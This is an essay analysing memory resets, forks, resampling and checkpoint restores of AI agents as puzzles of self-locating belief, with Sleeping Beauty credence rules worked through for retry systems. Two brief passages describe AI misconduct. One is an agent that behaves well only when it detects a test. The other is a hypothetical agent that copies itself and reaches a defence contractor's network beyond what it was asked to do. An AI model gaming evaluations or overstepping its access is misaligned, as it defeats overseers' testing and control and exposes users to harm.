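# Memory resets, forked sessions and state rollbacks of AI agents as problems of self-locating belief

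## Self-locating belief, Sleeping Beauty and duplication

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results. Suppose a company uses an agent to repair a broken payment script. If an attempt fails, a supervising program discards the context, restores the original script and starts the agent again with the same instructions, up to three times. The instructions fully explain this arrangement. An agent that has just started therefore knows how the system works but cannot tell whether it is making the first attempt or the third, because its context is the same in both cases.

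The agent is missing information about its own position, not about the script or the supervising program. An outsider could tell it that there were three attempts and that two of them failed, and it still would not know which of the three it was in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* distinguishes beliefs about one's own position in the world from beliefs about what the world is like. Philosophers measure both with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability. A credence of 1 is certainty, and most people give a credence of 1/2 to a fair coin landing heads.

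Retrying with an empty context is one of several routine operations that raise the question. Engineers also copy a session so that two continuations proceed from the same point, draw several answers from one context, and return an agent to a saved state after it has continued past that state. A run here means one stretch of execution from a given starting state. In all these cases, an agent may know how many runs there are, or how likely each possible number is, without knowing which run is its own. Philosophers and game theorists were arguing about forgetful and duplicated reasoners well before such software existed, and had already found that the ordinary theory of learning does not cover them.

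On the ordinary theory, a person learns by conditionalization. They set their credence in everything the new evidence rules out to zero, then scale up what is left until it adds to 1. A credence that has reached 1 can therefore never come down again. But as Meacham (2008) points out in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, somebody who looks at an accurate clock is certain that it is 9:00, and a minute later should be certain that it is not. In 1979, David Lewis had proposed representing such beliefs with centered worlds, which are complete ways the world could be with one person and one time marked in them. He thought that little else in the theory would need to change. The clock example suggests that more must change, and the disagreement about what should change has centred on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

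### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) gave the puzzle its standard form. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

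The puzzle has two intuitive answers. One is that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because on Sunday she was already sure that the coin was fair and that she would wake, so she has learned nothing. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3. On waking, Beauty could be in any of three situations, which Elga labels H1 (heads, Monday), T1 (tails, Monday) and T2 (tails, Tuesday). T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world and differ only in where Beauty is in that world, so the puzzle is about self-location as well as the coin toss.

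Elga specifies that the drug resets Beauty's state of belief to what it was just before she fell asleep, but adds that the problem could be posed even if no such drug existed, as long as the sleeper believes the description of the set-up. Likewise, an agent whose instructions falsely describe a retry system would face the same question about its credences as an agent in a real retry system.

The Sleeping Beauty case, which Elga did not invent, was named by Robert Stalnaker, who had encountered examples of the kind in unpublished work by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. *One Self* (Zuboff 1990), an essay on personal identity, contains a related case in which a drugged sleeper lies in each room of an enormous hotel. In one version of the game, the organizers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern fixed beforehand. In the other, they wake everybody.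 Zuboff argues that a sleeper who wakes without knowing which game the organizers played should overwhelmingly favour the one in which everybody wakes. Nobody in the hotel wakes twice, so forgetting plays no part, but as in Sleeping Beauty, the sleeper uses their own waking as evidence about how many wakings there are.

Game theorists have studied a problem with the same structure. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, examined absentmindedness, in which a single course of events passes through two points that the decision maker cannot tell apart. Their best-known example is a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit. Their fifth example is essentially Sleeping Beauty. Chance picks left or right, and the decision maker then reaches one decision point on the left or two in a row on the right,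 without being able to tell the three apart. They offer two ways to form beliefs about which point has been reached. If beliefs follow long-run frequencies of visits, each point gets 1/3. If the decision maker instead keeps the original probability of each course of events and splits it evenly among the points along it, the left point gets 1/2 and the two on the right get 1/4 each. Piccione and Rubinstein used the frequency definition in their analysis but said they had no firm view about which was right, whereas philosophers have taken firmer positions.

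### A copy instead of a second awakening

In the original problem, Beauty herself wakes a second time if the coin lands tails. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2007) describes a variant, Beauty and Doppelganger, in which she wakes only on Monday. If the coin lands tails, the experimenters create another person and wake her on Tuesday, with the same apparent memories and with experiences that feel just the same. Someone who wakes in this experiment has to ask who she is as well as what day it is.

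The reasoning that gave 1/3 still applies, because the waker again cannot tell whether she is Beauty after heads, Beauty after tails, or the copy. With N copies after tails instead of one, the same reasoning gives heads a credence of 1/(N + 2), which for a million copies is 1/1,000,002. Bostrom regards that result as a reason to distrust the reasoning. Bostrom also observes that the coin is unnecessary, since the existence of the copies could depend on whether the trillionth digit of π is even. The numbers stay the same as long as Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 that it is. This version is more realistic for a software agent, since whether its supervisor has made copies is usually a settled fact that the agent does not know.

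Some philosophers doubt that copying and re-waking should be treated alike. Kierland and Monton argued in 2005 that cases with two people differ fundamentally from cases in which one person wakes twice, a position Bostrom notes but does not examine at length. Zuboff held that two brains in exactly the same state carry a single experience belonging to a single subject, so two perfectly matching wakings would count as one. The rules below need a definite unit, and the natural choice for software is the run, so two executions count as two even if they are exactly alike. This is a stipulation that a follower of Zuboff could reject.

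### Three rules for the credence

The main positions can all be written in one form. Let H be a hypothesis about the world, for instance that the coin landed heads. Let P(H) be the prior credence in H, the one an agent has before it considers which run it might be in. Let E be its current evidence, which for a software agent is whatever its context contains. Each rule multiplies the prior by a weight w(H) and rescales:

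Cr(H) = P(H) × w(H) ÷ Σ (P(K) × w(K))

Cr(H) is the credence that the agent should have in H, given E. The sign Σ adds up the products for every rival hypothesis K, with H among them, so that the resulting credences sum to 1. Now let N be the number of runs that have evidence E, and T the total number of the agent's runs. Exp(… | H) stands for the average value of a quantity if H is true, and Pr(… | H) for the probability of an event if H is true. The rules disagree only about the weight:

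- The thirder rule: w(H) = Exp(N | H), the expected number of runs that have the evidence.
- Lewis's halfer rule: w(H) = Exp(N/T | H), the expected fraction of the agent's runs that have the evidence.
- The existence rule: w(H) = Pr(N ≥ 1 | H), the probability that at least one run has the evidence.

The thirder rule is also known as the self-indication assumption, a name from debates in cosmology about how many observers there are. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) gives an observer's probability for an event as the expected number of observers, counting only outcomes where the event occurs, divided by the expected number overall. For heads, that is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3.

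Lewis's halfer rule is a form of the self-sampling assumption, which treats one's own run as a random draw from all the runs in some class. The existence rule has two independent sources. In Meacham's version, compartmentalized conditionalization, the reasoner first eliminates every centered world that the evidence excludes, then rescales credence among whole worlds, and finally divides each world's credence among its remaining positions. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, has the reasoner condition on the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists and ignore the fact that this someone is oneself.

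A rule for assigning credence to hypotheses does not determine how to divide that credence among runs under the same hypothesis. In Sleeping Beauty, Elga, Lewis and Meacham all divide it equally between Monday and Tuesday, though Meacham does so only by assuming that the two days have equal priors. The table uses the same equal split.

| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday | Credence on waking that it is Monday |
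|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder rule | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Lewis's halfer rule | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Existence rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When Beauty wakes, one run has her evidence if the coin landed heads, and two do if it landed tails. The thirder weights the hypotheses by these counts, so heads gets 1/3. Lewis's rule uses the fraction of runs with her evidence, which is one out of one under heads and two out of two under tails, so heads stays at its prior of 1/2. The existence rule also gives 1/2, because some waking is certain either way. Then the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Exactly one run now has her evidence under each hypothesis, so the thirder gives heads 1/2. Under Lewis's rule, the fraction for tails drops to one out of two, and heads rises to 2/3. The existence rule still gives 1/2, because a Monday waking was certain either way.

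Meacham compares the accounts by how a person's credence in a world responds when the number of positions she might occupy in it changes but at least one remains. On Meacham's account, her credence stays the same. On Elga's, it rises and falls with the number of positions. On Lewis's, it falls when positions are removed but does not rise when they are added, an asymmetry many people find odd.

The same arithmetic applies to the agent with the payment script. Suppose half of such tasks end after one run and half take three. An agent with a fresh context that follows the thirder rule assigns probability 1/4 to its task ending after one run and 1/2 to being on its first attempt. Under the other two rules, these probabilities are 1/2 and 2/3.

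Two of the rules depend on an unstated choice that can change their answers. For Lewis's rule, the choice is which runs to count in T. Neal shows that counting every waking by every human being, not just Beauty's wakings during the experiment, moves the rule's answer from 1/2 to almost exactly 1/3. The thirder rule doesn't depend on this choice, because the number of runs counted cancels out.

The existence rule's answer depends on whether the two wakings are really identical. Neal thinks that in any realistic experiment they would not be, since a fly might crawl up the wall on one day and down it on the other. Suppose that the exact details Beauty notices had probability q of occurring on any given waking, independently of the other. After heads, the chance that some waking has those details is q. After tails it is 2q − q², because there are two wakings. Her credence in heads is then 1/(3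 − q), which is 1/2 if the details are sure to be the same (q = 1) and very nearly 1/3 if q is tiny. So the table's existence row holds only for wakings that match exactly, and Neal, who uses this rule, sides with the thirders about Beauty.

### Who holds which position

Elga's answer has the most adherents. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority of published positions, including Dorr, Horgan and Titelbaum. Barlow reports the mathematician Peter Winkler's view that most philosophers are thirders but that publication bias hides this in the literature. Lewis answered Elga in 2001 with the figures in the table's middle row, and Bradley and Schwarz have since defended that position. Double halfers say 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day. Ackermans lists Bostrom, Briggs, Meacham and Pust as double halfers.

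These labels sort people by their answers, but people who give the same answer may use different rules. Bostrom, for instance, reaches the double halfer's numbers without the existence rule, by arguing that the class of wakings to which Beauty should compare herself changes when she learns that it is Monday. Barlow also mentions others who think that the problem is ambiguous or has no determinate answer. The camps argue partly about how forgetting affects evidence and partly about what Beauty should bet, and no argument has ended the dispute.

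### Why software makes the case ordinary

Sleeping Beauty remains hypothetical with a human subject. No drug erases a day cleanly, and Neal doubts that two wakings could feel exactly alike even in principle. Barlow remarks that an AI subject removes some of the quibbles, since the cells can be virtual, the experimenter can control what the subject observes, and the erasure can be complete. An agent's context is text, and two runs can start from identical text. By default, a simple retry system produces the exact match that Neal considered too fantastic to build an argument on, and the match lasts at least until a tool result differs.

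*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) treats every session of Claude, Anthropic's language model, as being in Beauty's condition, with no access to its earlier invocations. This seems too broad. Beauty knows the protocol, and she knows that every waking will look the same. A session whose context includes a date, a user's name or a file from an earlier session may have little doubt about its place in the sequence, even though it has lost its memory. Whether an agent is in Beauty's condition depends on what its designers leave in the context. For example, they can write the attempt number into the instructions, which is like telling Beauty that it is Monday.

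The designers can also log every run, which no one could do for Beauty's imagined repetitions. From the log they can measure how often a task takes one run and how often three, and use those frequencies in place of a guessed prior. The log alone does not determine which rule to use. Barlow illustrates this with a series of weekly Beauty experiments. In the long run, half of the weeks are heads weeks, but a third of the wakings fall in heads weeks. Both frequencies are correct, and both can be calculated from the same record.

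## What resets, forks, resampling and restores keep and erase

The drug in Elga's puzzle returns Beauty's whole state of belief to an earlier point. Software operations are more selective. A restart can erase an agent's conversation and keep its files, while an undo command can revert the files and keep the conversation. What an agent can tell about its position afterwards depends on which of its parts the operation changed, so it helps to divide an agent into five parts.

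### The five parts of an agent

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training. Everyone who uses a given model uses the same weights, and a conversation does not change them.

The model uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A surrounding program, often called a harness, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The harness also carries out the model's tool calls.

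Memory files are notes that outlast a conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent saves its own notes in MEMORY.md. According to Anthropic, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, load at the start of every session.

The workspace is the folder of files that the agent works on. The outside world is everything else that the agent's tools can reach, such as databases, websites and other people's inboxes. They count as one part here because both keep the effects of the agent's actions, whatever happens to its context.

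The labels are the session ID, the clock and the random seed, which is the number a program derives its random draws from. They often differ between runs that are otherwise alike. The agent can use them to locate itself only if the harness writes them into the context or a tool can look them up.

The model's internal state does not need its own entry as a sixth part, because the harness can discard it and rebuild it from the weights and the context. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a model computes vectors for each token it reads, stores them in a cache and consults them at every later token. A great deal of information passes this way. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate streams from earlier positions.

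Of the five parts, only the context counts as evidence under the three credence rules. The others provide evidence when information from them enters the context. For example, an agent that lists the files in its folder and finds a half-finished patch learns that someone, quite possibly an earlier run, worked there before it.

### Fresh starts and compaction

A fresh start gives the agent an empty context. In Claude Code, the user opens a new session or types `/clear`, which Anthropic describes as starting a new task while keeping project memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, `/clear` starts a new chat. The weights stay the same, the memory files load again, and the workspace remains as the last run left it. The old conversation stays on disk, where the user can reopen it, but it is not in the new run's context.

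So discarding the conversation is not enough to put an agent in Beauty's condition. The payment-script agent's supervisor also restored the original script; otherwise the agent would have found the first attempt's edits during the second. Claude Code's memory can also reveal which attempt the agent is on, because a note saved during the first may load at the start of the second.

Compaction replaces a long context with a summary. Claude Code compacts automatically as the context approaches its size limit, and Codex users can trigger compaction with `/compact`, which OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* recommends after long runs. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, when a user reopens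 a compacted session, the harness loads the latest summary, the messages that this compaction left intact and everything since, but not the messages that the summary replaced.

A distinction from game theory separates these two kinds of forgetting. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recall as perfect at a decision point if the agent can reconstruct, from what it now has, the sequence of situations it has been in and the actions it has taken. Otherwise recall is imperfect, and absentmindedness, the condition of Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, is one kind of imperfect recall. Compaction nearly always loses some recall, but it seldom makes an agent absentminded, because a summary of earlier work is evidence that the work happened. A retry from identical text does make the agent absentminded.

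### Forks, resampled answers and replays

A fork starts a new session with a copy of an existing session's history. Anthropic describes the result as two independent sessions, each with its own ID, and forking leaves the original unchanged. In Codex, the fork command likewise copies the stored history into a conversation with a new ID, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. Users of the Codex terminal program can also step back through their earlier messages and fork from any of them.

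Forking a session in Claude Code copies the conversation but not the file system. If the forked agent edits a file, the file changes for every session working in the same folder. Suppose an agent has read a login module, and its user then forks the session to try two designs, one in each branch. Both branches' contexts contain the original module. Once one branch rewrites it, the other's context is out of date, and each may overwrite the other's work. Users can prevent this by giving each branch a separate directory, for example with the worktree feature of the version-control program Git.

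Even the conversation may differ between branches from the start. When a user branches from inside a running Claude Code session, background jobs keep running, and their output appears only in the new branch. Permissions the user granted for the session also carry over, whereas a fork in a separate process starts without them, so the agent has to ask again. An agent that knew these details could sometimes work out which branch it was in.

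A fork also does not always lead to two active continuations. The branch command moves the user into the copy and leaves the original on disk. If nobody reopens the original, only the copy continues, and the copied history does not show whether anybody will reopen it. Conversely, if a user opens one session in two terminals without forking it, the messages from both go into a single transcript, and the next run to load it gets a history that no single run produced.

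Resampling leaves more in place than a fork. The weights and context stay the same, and the harness draws another output with fresh randomness. As long as the outputs are only text, nothing outside changes, so every sample starts from the same point and differs only in its random draws. Once a sample uses tools, its actions can alter what the next one finds. Codex applies the same idea to whole tasks in the cloud, where a user can request one to four attempts with an option that OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* calls best-of-N.

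To replay a run exactly, the harness has to use the same weights, context and random draws, and feed back the recorded result of every tool call and clock reading. It is disputed whether the replay counts as a second run or as the first run again, but the agent's evidence is the same at every step.

Some software uses "replay" to mean what this report calls a restore followed by a new run. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves checkpoints as an agent moves from step to step. When a developer replays from a checkpoint, the framework keeps the saved results of the earlier steps but runs the later ones again. LangChain warns that this includes calls to the model and to outside services, which may return different results.

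### Restores and what they leave behind

Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints. From a checkpoint, the user can restore the conversation, the code, or both.

The choice affects what the agent can tell about where it is in the session. If the user restores only the code, the agent still has the whole conversation in its context, including a record of edits that are now gone. If the user restores only the conversation, the agent returns to an earlier context, but the files contain work it has no record of doing. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file that the agent read earlier changes on disk, so a restored agent may get a hint that something has happened, but an edit by a human colleague would produce the same note. Restoring both comes closest to what the experimenters do to Beauty.

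Claude Code's checkpoints miss file changes that the agent made by running terminal commands, and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. They normally leave out changes that the user or another session made at the same time, unless these touched the same files. A restore also skips files that are links to other files. No checkpoint can undo what the agent did to a remote system, such as a database or a live website. Codex has a rollback that drops the most recent turns from the context and writes a marker to the stored log. OpenAI refers users to their usual Git workflow for restoring files.

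Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, show how restoring a checkpoint can go wrong. An agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval for a single purchase and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider a second supplier. If the supervising program checks only the restored workspace, the agent may ask for the same approval again, or go ahead with the second supplier although it has already authorized payment to the first. They propose keeping a record that the agent cannot modify and that links each repeated call to the action it repeats. When the restored agent asks for approval again, it then receives the approval the school has already given.

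A restore and a fork can be the same operation on the conversation. According to LangChain, resuming from a past checkpoint in LangGraph always creates a new fork in the history and keeps the original history on record. The difference is in the files and outside systems, which match the copied conversation at the moment of a fork but, after a restore, may include the effects of everything that happened since the checkpoint.

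The table gives the usual result of each operation.

| Operation | Weights | Context | Memory files | Workspace and outside world | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Same | Empty except for instructions and loaded notes | Kept | Kept, unless a supervisor cleans up | New session ID, later time, new random draws |
| Compaction | Same | Summary in place of some or all of the history | Kept | Kept | Same session ID, later time |
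| Fork | Same | Copied up to the branch point | Shared | Shared, unless each branch has its own folder | New session ID for the copy, new random draws |
| Resampling | Same | Same | Kept | Same, if the outputs are only text | New random draws |
| Exact replay | Same | Same at every step | Same wherever the agent reads them | Recorded results in place of new actions | Same random draws and same recorded clock readings, at a later real time |
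| Restore | Same | Back to the checkpoint | Kept, unless the restore covers them | Some file edits undone, remote effects kept | Usually same session ID, later time, new random draws |

The column for weights assumes that nobody switches models, but users can do so in the middle of a session. If a Codex user reopens a conversation with a different model, the harness adds an instruction about the switch to the next turn. An agent's context can also record events that did not happen. LangGraph lets a developer edit a saved state before continuing from it, and even mark steps as finished that never ran.

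### Why designers make agents forget

Economists have mostly assumed that human players in a game remember everything. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that this is partly because making a person forget something specific is generally either impossible or unethical. But designers can build an AI system that forgets everything immediately, one that shares all its data with every copy of itself, or anything in between.

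Privacy is the reason for erasing memory that applies most directly to agents serving many people. Conitzer notes that a system that remembers without limit and shares its memories raises concerns about privacy, security and whether it still acts in each user's interest. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors. Candidates have to reveal their HIV status and medical history, and many would be reluctant to do so unless the system's designers had made it delete whatever it learned about the people it turned down. European data protection law already contains a right to be forgotten. An inventor faces a similar problem when they must show an idea to an investor to get funding but then risk losing the idea to the investor. An agent that evaluates the invention and then forgets it might avoid this risk.

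If the donor system deletes every trace of the unsuitable candidates, including the fact that it saw them, it cannot determine how many came before the one it is examining now. The candidates did not ask it to erase the count, and a count alone would normally reveal nothing about any of them.

Resets also save space and computation, since a context has a maximum size and the model has to process what is in it. When a subscriber reopens a long Claude Code conversation after a long break, the program may estimate how much of their usage limit the old conversation alone would use, and offer to start a new one instead. Designers of poker programs have made them forget for a related reason, because a player with less to remember faces a smaller game that a computer can solve.

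People mostly fork and restore sessions to explore alternatives or recover from mistakes. Anthropic suggests using checkpoints to try several approaches without losing the starting point, and to undo changes that broke something. When work moves between machines, Anthropic says that passing only the results into a fresh session is often more robust than moving the old transcript.

Testing differs from these cases because the designers want the agent to be ignorant of its position. Developers and governments try out agents in simulated environments, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that such tests work only if the agent cannot distinguish the simulation from real use. Otherwise it could behave well only during tests, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. The agent must therefore also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. In the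 other cases, the ignorance is mostly a by-product, and a line of text such as "this is the second attempt" would usually remove it without interfering much with the purpose of the operation.

### What counts as one agent

So far, "the agent" has meant whatever goes through these operations. After a fork, it is not obvious what that is. People have made several proposals for what to count as the agent, for different purposes.

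*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the question as a legal one. In its opening story, a user lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. What the paper calls thin identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one.

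Copying is one of the six difficulties they list for thick identity. A copy may include only the weights, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and it is unclear which of two copies is the original. They propose to avoid this problem with an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity owned by humans and run by AIs that act in its name with a digital certificate. They expect the AI managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because the corporation would hold money and computing power that the managers need. The result would be a coherent unit that could contain thousands of runs or several different models, and nobody would have to count copies to identify it.

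Philosophers have asked instead which entity, if any, has something like a mind. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular machine running the model is also a poor candidate, since one conversation may pass through servers in several cities while each server handles many conversations at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place.

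Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, along with two variants that also take account of the persona the model has adopted. Chalmers goes further, because a conversation may switch from one model to another. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to threads of conversation-based memory. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects one computational step to the next for anything to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a large amount of cached information passes from token to token.

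Other proposals focus on character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the entity with a mind is a character that a user and one or more models sustain together, so it belongs to the conversation rather than to any model. A character may also appear in many places. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) compares the recognizable manner of Claude's answers to a guitarist's style, which other players can imitate and nobody would count as an individual. Loi also reports six framings of an AI self from *The Artificial Self* (2026) by Douglas and colleagues: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and scaffolded or situated system. Douglas and colleagues tested whether models can adopt these boundaries of the self and whether doing so changes their behaviour. Loi notes that a model adopting a boundary would not show that the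 boundary is real.

None of these units works well for asking which attempt, branch or pass is under way. If the agent is the model, that question has no answer, because the model is running all the attempts. Sessions are too coarse. A rewind in Claude Code keeps the first and second passes through a decision in the same session, but the agent on the second pass may be unable to tell which pass it is in. A character can span all of these and more. Counting runs distinguishes attempts, branches and passes, and it requires no view about minds or legal responsibility. Conitzer's discussion of memory also supports counting runs, since he suggests that when a designer erases a system's memory as it begins to serve a new user, one may think of the result as more than one agent.

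It can also be unclear where one run ends and the next begins, which affects one of the three credence rules. Suppose a user closes a session in the evening and reopens it the next morning with the full context. This could count as one run or two. The thirder rule and the existence rule give the same answer either way, because they depend only on runs that have the agent's current evidence, and the morning context already contains the evening's work. Lewis's halfer rule also depends on the total number of runs. Suppose a newly started agent gives probability 1/2 to such an interruption. If the reopened session counts as a second run, only half the agent's runs under that hypothesis have the opening context, and Lewis's rule lowers the probability to 1/3. If it counts as the same run, the probability stays at 1/2.

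The convention that fits the software best treats reopening and compaction as continuing a run, because execution resumes where it stopped. A new run begins with each fresh start, each continuation of a fork, each resampled output and each restore.

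## Restarting an agent without its memory

For readers who don't enjoy philosophical puzzles, Conitzer gives the example of a car with a driving assistant that takes control only in certain dangerous situations and keeps no record of having done so. Half of the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. Conitzer asks how likely it is that the driver is careful when the assistant takes control, and notes that the answer may matter for the driving decisions the assistant is about to make.

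The example has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with a careful driver in place of heads. Each intervention is a separate run, and the assistant cannot tell whether it is intervening for the only time with a careful driver, or for the first or second time with a careless one. Its credence that the driver is careful should be 1/3 under the thirder rule and 1/2 under the other two rules.

Anthropic treats such forgetting as normal for agents on long projects. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, the company writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

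### Beauty's experiment as a retry system

Suppose a supervising program gives an agent easy and hard tasks equally often. The agent finishes an easy task in one run. A hard task takes three runs, and the agent starts each one without memory of the earlier runs. Each part of the Sleeping Beauty experiment then has a counterpart in this setup.

| Beauty's experiment | The retry system |
|---|---|
| The researchers explain the experiment on Sunday | The agent's instructions describe the retries |
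| A fair coin lands heads or tails | The task is easy or hard, at even odds |
| Beauty wakes once or twice | The agent starts once or three times |
| A drug erases her memory of each waking | The supervising program discards the context and restores the files |
| The researchers tell her that it is Monday | The supervising program adds "this is attempt 1" to the context |

The odds are the same as in the payment-script example, so an agent that starts without an attempt number has credence 1/4 in "easy" under the thirder rule and 1/2 under Lewis's rule and the existence rule. If it then learns from the program that this is attempt 1, its credence rises to 1/2 under the thirder rule and 3/4 under Lewis's rule, and stays at 1/2 under the existence rule.

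### The argument from symmetry

Elga argues for 1/3 by comparing Beauty's possible situations in pairs, and the same argument applies here. The agent could be on its only attempt at an easy task (E1) or on its first, second or third attempt at a hard one (H1, H2 or H3). If it learned that the task was hard, nothing in its context would favour one attempt over another, so it should find H1, H2 and H3 equally likely. If it learned instead that this was attempt 1, it would be in E1 or H1. It would then have no more reason to think the task easy than its designers had before they started it, so it should find E1 and H1 equally likely. Each of the four positions therefore gets a credence of 1/4.

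The comparison of E1 with H1 is the controversial part. Elga supports it by noting that the researchers could wake Beauty on Monday first and toss the coin afterwards to decide whether to wake her again. On Monday she would then be predicting the toss of a fair coin, and a credence other than 1/2 would be hard to defend. A task's difficulty, by contrast, is already settled while the agent works on it. But engineers could match Elga's version with a program that runs every task once and then picks half of them at random for two more runs, as an audit. An agent that knew it was on the first run would have to assign credence 1/2 to its task being picked.

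Bostrom replies that this step is only an appeal to intuition. By a standard principle, credences should match known chances, except when someone has information about the outcome that the chances leave out. Thirders and Lewis disagree about whether "it is Monday" is information of that kind. Bostrom therefore judges the thirder's reasoning by its consequences, and his main example is a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely.

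An agent can end up in the position of the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose it gives 1% credence to a bug that restarts the same task 10,000 times, and otherwise expects the task to run once. By the thirder rule, it should be about 99% sure on starting that it is in the loop. If the company's records show that 1% of tasks hit this bug, the agent is right, because about 99% of all runs are then in the loop. The conclusion is much harder to accept if nobody has ever seen the bug and the 1% is a guess. The agent then becomes nearly certain of a malfunction mainly because the imagined malfunction involves many runs.

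### Counting runs and counting tasks

The long-run frequency argument for the thirder position does not depend on symmetry. Over 1,000 tasks, the 500 easy ones take 500 runs and the 500 hard ones take 1,500, so a quarter of all runs are on easy tasks.

The same log can test a prediction that an agent might actually have to make, which is whether the present run will finish the task. Each task gets finished once, so 1,000 of the 2,000 runs succeed. The thirder rule predicts this rate, since the agent succeeds in E1 and H3, which together have credence 1/2. A halfer who gives 1/2 to "easy" and splits the rest equally among H1, H2 and H3 predicts success with probability 2/3. This matches the average over tasks of the share of successful runs, which is 1 for an easy task and 1/3 for a hard one. But the agent's question is about the present run, so the halfer's forecasts would look overconfident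 when checked run by run.

Bostrom accepts the frequency argument when the experiment is actually repeated many times. His hybrid model divides the credence of each possible world equally among the positions in it that look the same to the reasoner. A long series of experiments contains about twice as many actual tails wakings as heads wakings, so on his model Beauty should give heads a credence of about 1/3. If she goes through the experiment only once, she should give it 1/2. For two rounds, when she cannot tell which one she is in, he calculates 5/12.

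On the hybrid model, the driving assistant's credence should depend on how many cars the manufacturer has sold. If it has sold one, the assistant should assign 1/2 to its driver being careful. If it has sold two and the assistant cannot tell which one it is in, the credence drops to 5/12, and it approaches 1/3 as the fleet grows. This is a real weakness of the hybrid model, because selling a second car to a stranger gives the assistant no evidence about the first car's driver. The thirder rule gives 1/3 for a fleet of any size.

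The hybrid model also treats agents on distinctive tasks differently from the assistant. An agent repairing a payment script can read the script, so its context differs from those of runs on other tasks. Only the attempts at this repair look alike, however many tasks the company runs, so the model gives 1/2, as it would if the experiment happened only once.

### Whether starting tells the agent anything

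Lewis argues for 1/2 on the grounds that Beauty learns nothing by waking, and the same argument applies to the agent. Some run was certain to start with this context, so the agent should keep the designers' credence.

Elga agrees that Beauty learns nothing new, in the sense that waking rules out no possible world. He holds that her credence should change anyway, because her position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. The agent's credence in "easy" would be 1/2 if it knew this was attempt 1, and 0 if it knew this was a later attempt. By the thirder rule the two cases are equally likely, so its credence is the average, 1/4.

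Ackermans has tried to refute Lewis using only principles that Lewis accepted. He imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream every night, in which she can reason but does not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. She has this dream however the coin lands, so her credence in heads during the dream is still 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, and this must lower her credence in heads.

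Engineers could build the software version. For every task, the harness loads three copies of the agent into places 1, 2 and 3 without telling them which place they are in. It then sends a start signal to place 1 if the task is easy, and to all three places in turn if it is hard. Before the signal, a copy should consider the six combinations of difficulty and place equally likely. A copy that receives the signal can rule out an easy task in place 2 or 3. Only one of the four remaining combinations has an easy task, so the copy's credence that its task is easy should be 1/4.

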